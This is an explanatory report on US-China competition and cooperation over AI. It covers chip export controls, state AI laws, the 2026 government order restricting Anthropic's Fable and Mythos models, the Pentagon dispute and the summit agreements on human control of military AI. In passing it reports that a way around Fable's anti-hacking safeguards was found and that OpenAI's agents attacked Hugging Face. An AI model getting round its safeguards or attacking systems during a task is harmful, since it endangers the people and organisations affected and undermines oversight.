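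The missile gap was a similar mistake. In 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, still well above the true figure of four.

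The United States kept building anyway and had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union, which now really was far behind, built even faster and had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles by about 1970. Rendall and colleagues fear a similar reaction over AI from China, which may not be racing now but could feel it has to if Americans keep insisting there is a race.

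American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In the summer of 1949, its best guess was that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. So a government can't simply assume that its rival is weaker than it looks, but it can spend money on finding out and decide in advance what it will do if the rival turns out to be far behind.

### Rules that failed and rules that passed

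Competition with China has been a standard argument against regulating AI since Trump returned to office. In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and made American dominance in AI official policy. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race.

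In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said that a patchwork of state rules would help China. But on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after politicians from both parties objected that it would undo laws protecting children, musicians and consumers.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again on the grounds that the country was in a race. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, about a week later.

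Both laws are fairly mild. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers whose models caused great harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, which is a concern unrelated to China. The argument about China has some influence, but ordinary politics can defeat it, and regulation can also fail for other reasons.

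Since August 2023, China has generally required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering chatbots to the public. These rules are more about political content than loss of control over AI, but complying with them still takes time and money. An American company seems very unlikely to lose its lead because it had to publish a safety plan. But the argument that regulation would help China catch up deserves a serious answer when a law would stop American companies from training new models for a year.

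Trump has become somewhat more open to regulation. In mid-September 2026 he said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, but by the end of the month he had signed the voluntary White House Accord. Frudd reports that in November Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition protects investors more obviously than the American lead.

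### Who may use the chips

The United States has used its control of advanced chips to decide who can build powerful AI. In October 2022 it restricted sales of the best chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. A year later it restricted more chips and extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop China from buying through middlemen, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

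US policy on chip exports then changed several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April Trump's officials had blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits. That summer they allowed the sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share.

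China also had some leverage, because the United States was ahead in AI but still needed Chinese minerals. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, tightened its export controls on them. The United States then suspended the new rule for a year as part of trade negotiations, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

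The largest remaining gap in US chip controls was that Chinese companies, which could not buy the best chips, could still rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. DeepSeek used about 2,000 comparable chips to train V3, an unusually cheap model released in 2024, so almost any serious training run would exceed the limit.

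The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company might therefore need Washington's permission to build a data centre in Malaysia, while an American competitor there would not. This is close to the law of the stronger, because Malaysia has done nothing to threaten the United States but can't make these chips itself.

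American law may still limit what the US government can do. The Commerce Department now claims that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously advised that its export rules didn't cover computing power provided as a service, and had lobbied for a bill to give it more authority. A data centre owner could use both facts to challenge the department's claim in court.

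Over four years, the United States has tightened, loosened and retightened its chip controls, though its rivalry with China has continued throughout. Many of the changes must therefore have other causes, including trade deals, lobbying and disagreements within the government. The November rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules.

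### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the US government used export controls on an AI model, apparently for the first time. Anthropic had begun releasing Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards to stop people from using it for serious hacking, on 9 June. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around the safeguards.

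The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. It argued that the flaw was narrow and that the same trick worked on rival models, which the government had not restricted.

The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its future frontier models before release and to assign staff to work on the government's concerns.

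The US government would hardly have switched off the best model of one of its leading companies if it had cared only about beating China. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who found it absurd that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China but bar the British from using American models. Others thought Anthropic had provoked the order by publicly saying how dangerous Mythos was. If other labs draw the same lesson, they may become less frank about the dangers of their own models.

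The order was a warning to American allies. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded by raising the issue of technological sovereignty and pointing to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). That investment is small next to the $965 billion at which investors had just valued Anthropic. British users mostly waited, though they could still use older Claude models or other companies' products. A country whose hospitals and power grid depended on one foreign model would be much worse off.

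### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government over military use. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI suppliers' models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. When it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged the label in federal court and was still fighting it in mid-June.

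The government showed that it could punish a developer for its terms, but it had not made Anthropic drop them. American forces kept using Claude in operations against Iran, presumably because they could not replace it quickly. The punishment didn't ruin Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion about two months after the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic's promises in June were about testing and security, and Bove mentions no concession on weapons or surveillance.

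Most companies would find it harder than Anthropic did to hold out against the Pentagon. Anthropic had plenty of private customers and one of the best models, while a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in. The Pentagon can also buy from other labs, so one developer's refusal keeps AI out of autonomous weapons only if its rivals also refuse or their models are much worse. Competition between labs therefore weakens each lab's ability to insist on its terms.

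The government could also apply pressure through the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put defence orders first, although it is unclear whether he could use it to force a company to remove limits from a model. So far, the government has found it much easier to stop Anthropic from selling a model than to make it sell one on terms it rejects. A Chinese company would be less able to refuse, because a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

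### From Geneva to Lima

The United States and China have also tried to agree on limits. Biden and Xi decided to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Americans wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. The Chinese dismissed this as academic and wanted to talk about chip controls. Sullivan said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Their suspicion is understandable, since the United States is also restricting China's access to chips.

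That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country and included no inspections, but it addressed a real possibility. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground.

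Trump's officials showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Mythos alarmed both governments. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, American officials said they wanted to discuss a channel for AI emergencies. The two leaders agreed to set one up only when they met again in Washington in September.

### The incident channel

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's summary of the September summit, which announced a channel between the US and China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House also did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

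The attack on Hugging Face shows why a channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. But the American government can only pass on what it knows, and it learned of its own companies' accidents partly because the companies chose to disclose them.

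Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. California's law already requires such reports, but they go to the state's emergency office. An emergency channel between the two governments therefore depends on domestic regulation, which American politicians have resisted on the grounds that the US must beat China.

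### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He also said neither should have illusions about their differences.

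Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general statement from Xi, who called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

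As Bessent describes it, the understanding is broader than the one in Lima because it also covers conventional war. But his wording is loose. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target that an AI system picks is involved in the decision, and a drone that chooses its own target might not be taking a "major" action. In September, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and nothing in Bessent's account would stop it. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, since a drone that can operate with or without a human looks the same either way.

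Neither government announced limits on computing power, training more capable models or the speed of development. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States had to stay ahead because AI attacks come from Chinese models. His claim about attacks was wrong as a generalization, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier.

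The new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's ministries objected to it, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that Beijing's summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results might be close to the most the US and China can manage for now. China is behind, but close enough to think it can catch up, so neither side wants to freeze the contest. Other experts were content with a modest start in which each country explains what worries it, and even that could help if the two are in a trust dilemma.

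Rendall and colleagues propose that rival states begin by sharing safety research, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is harder with AI because a method that makes a system follow instructions reliably would also make it a better weapon, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.
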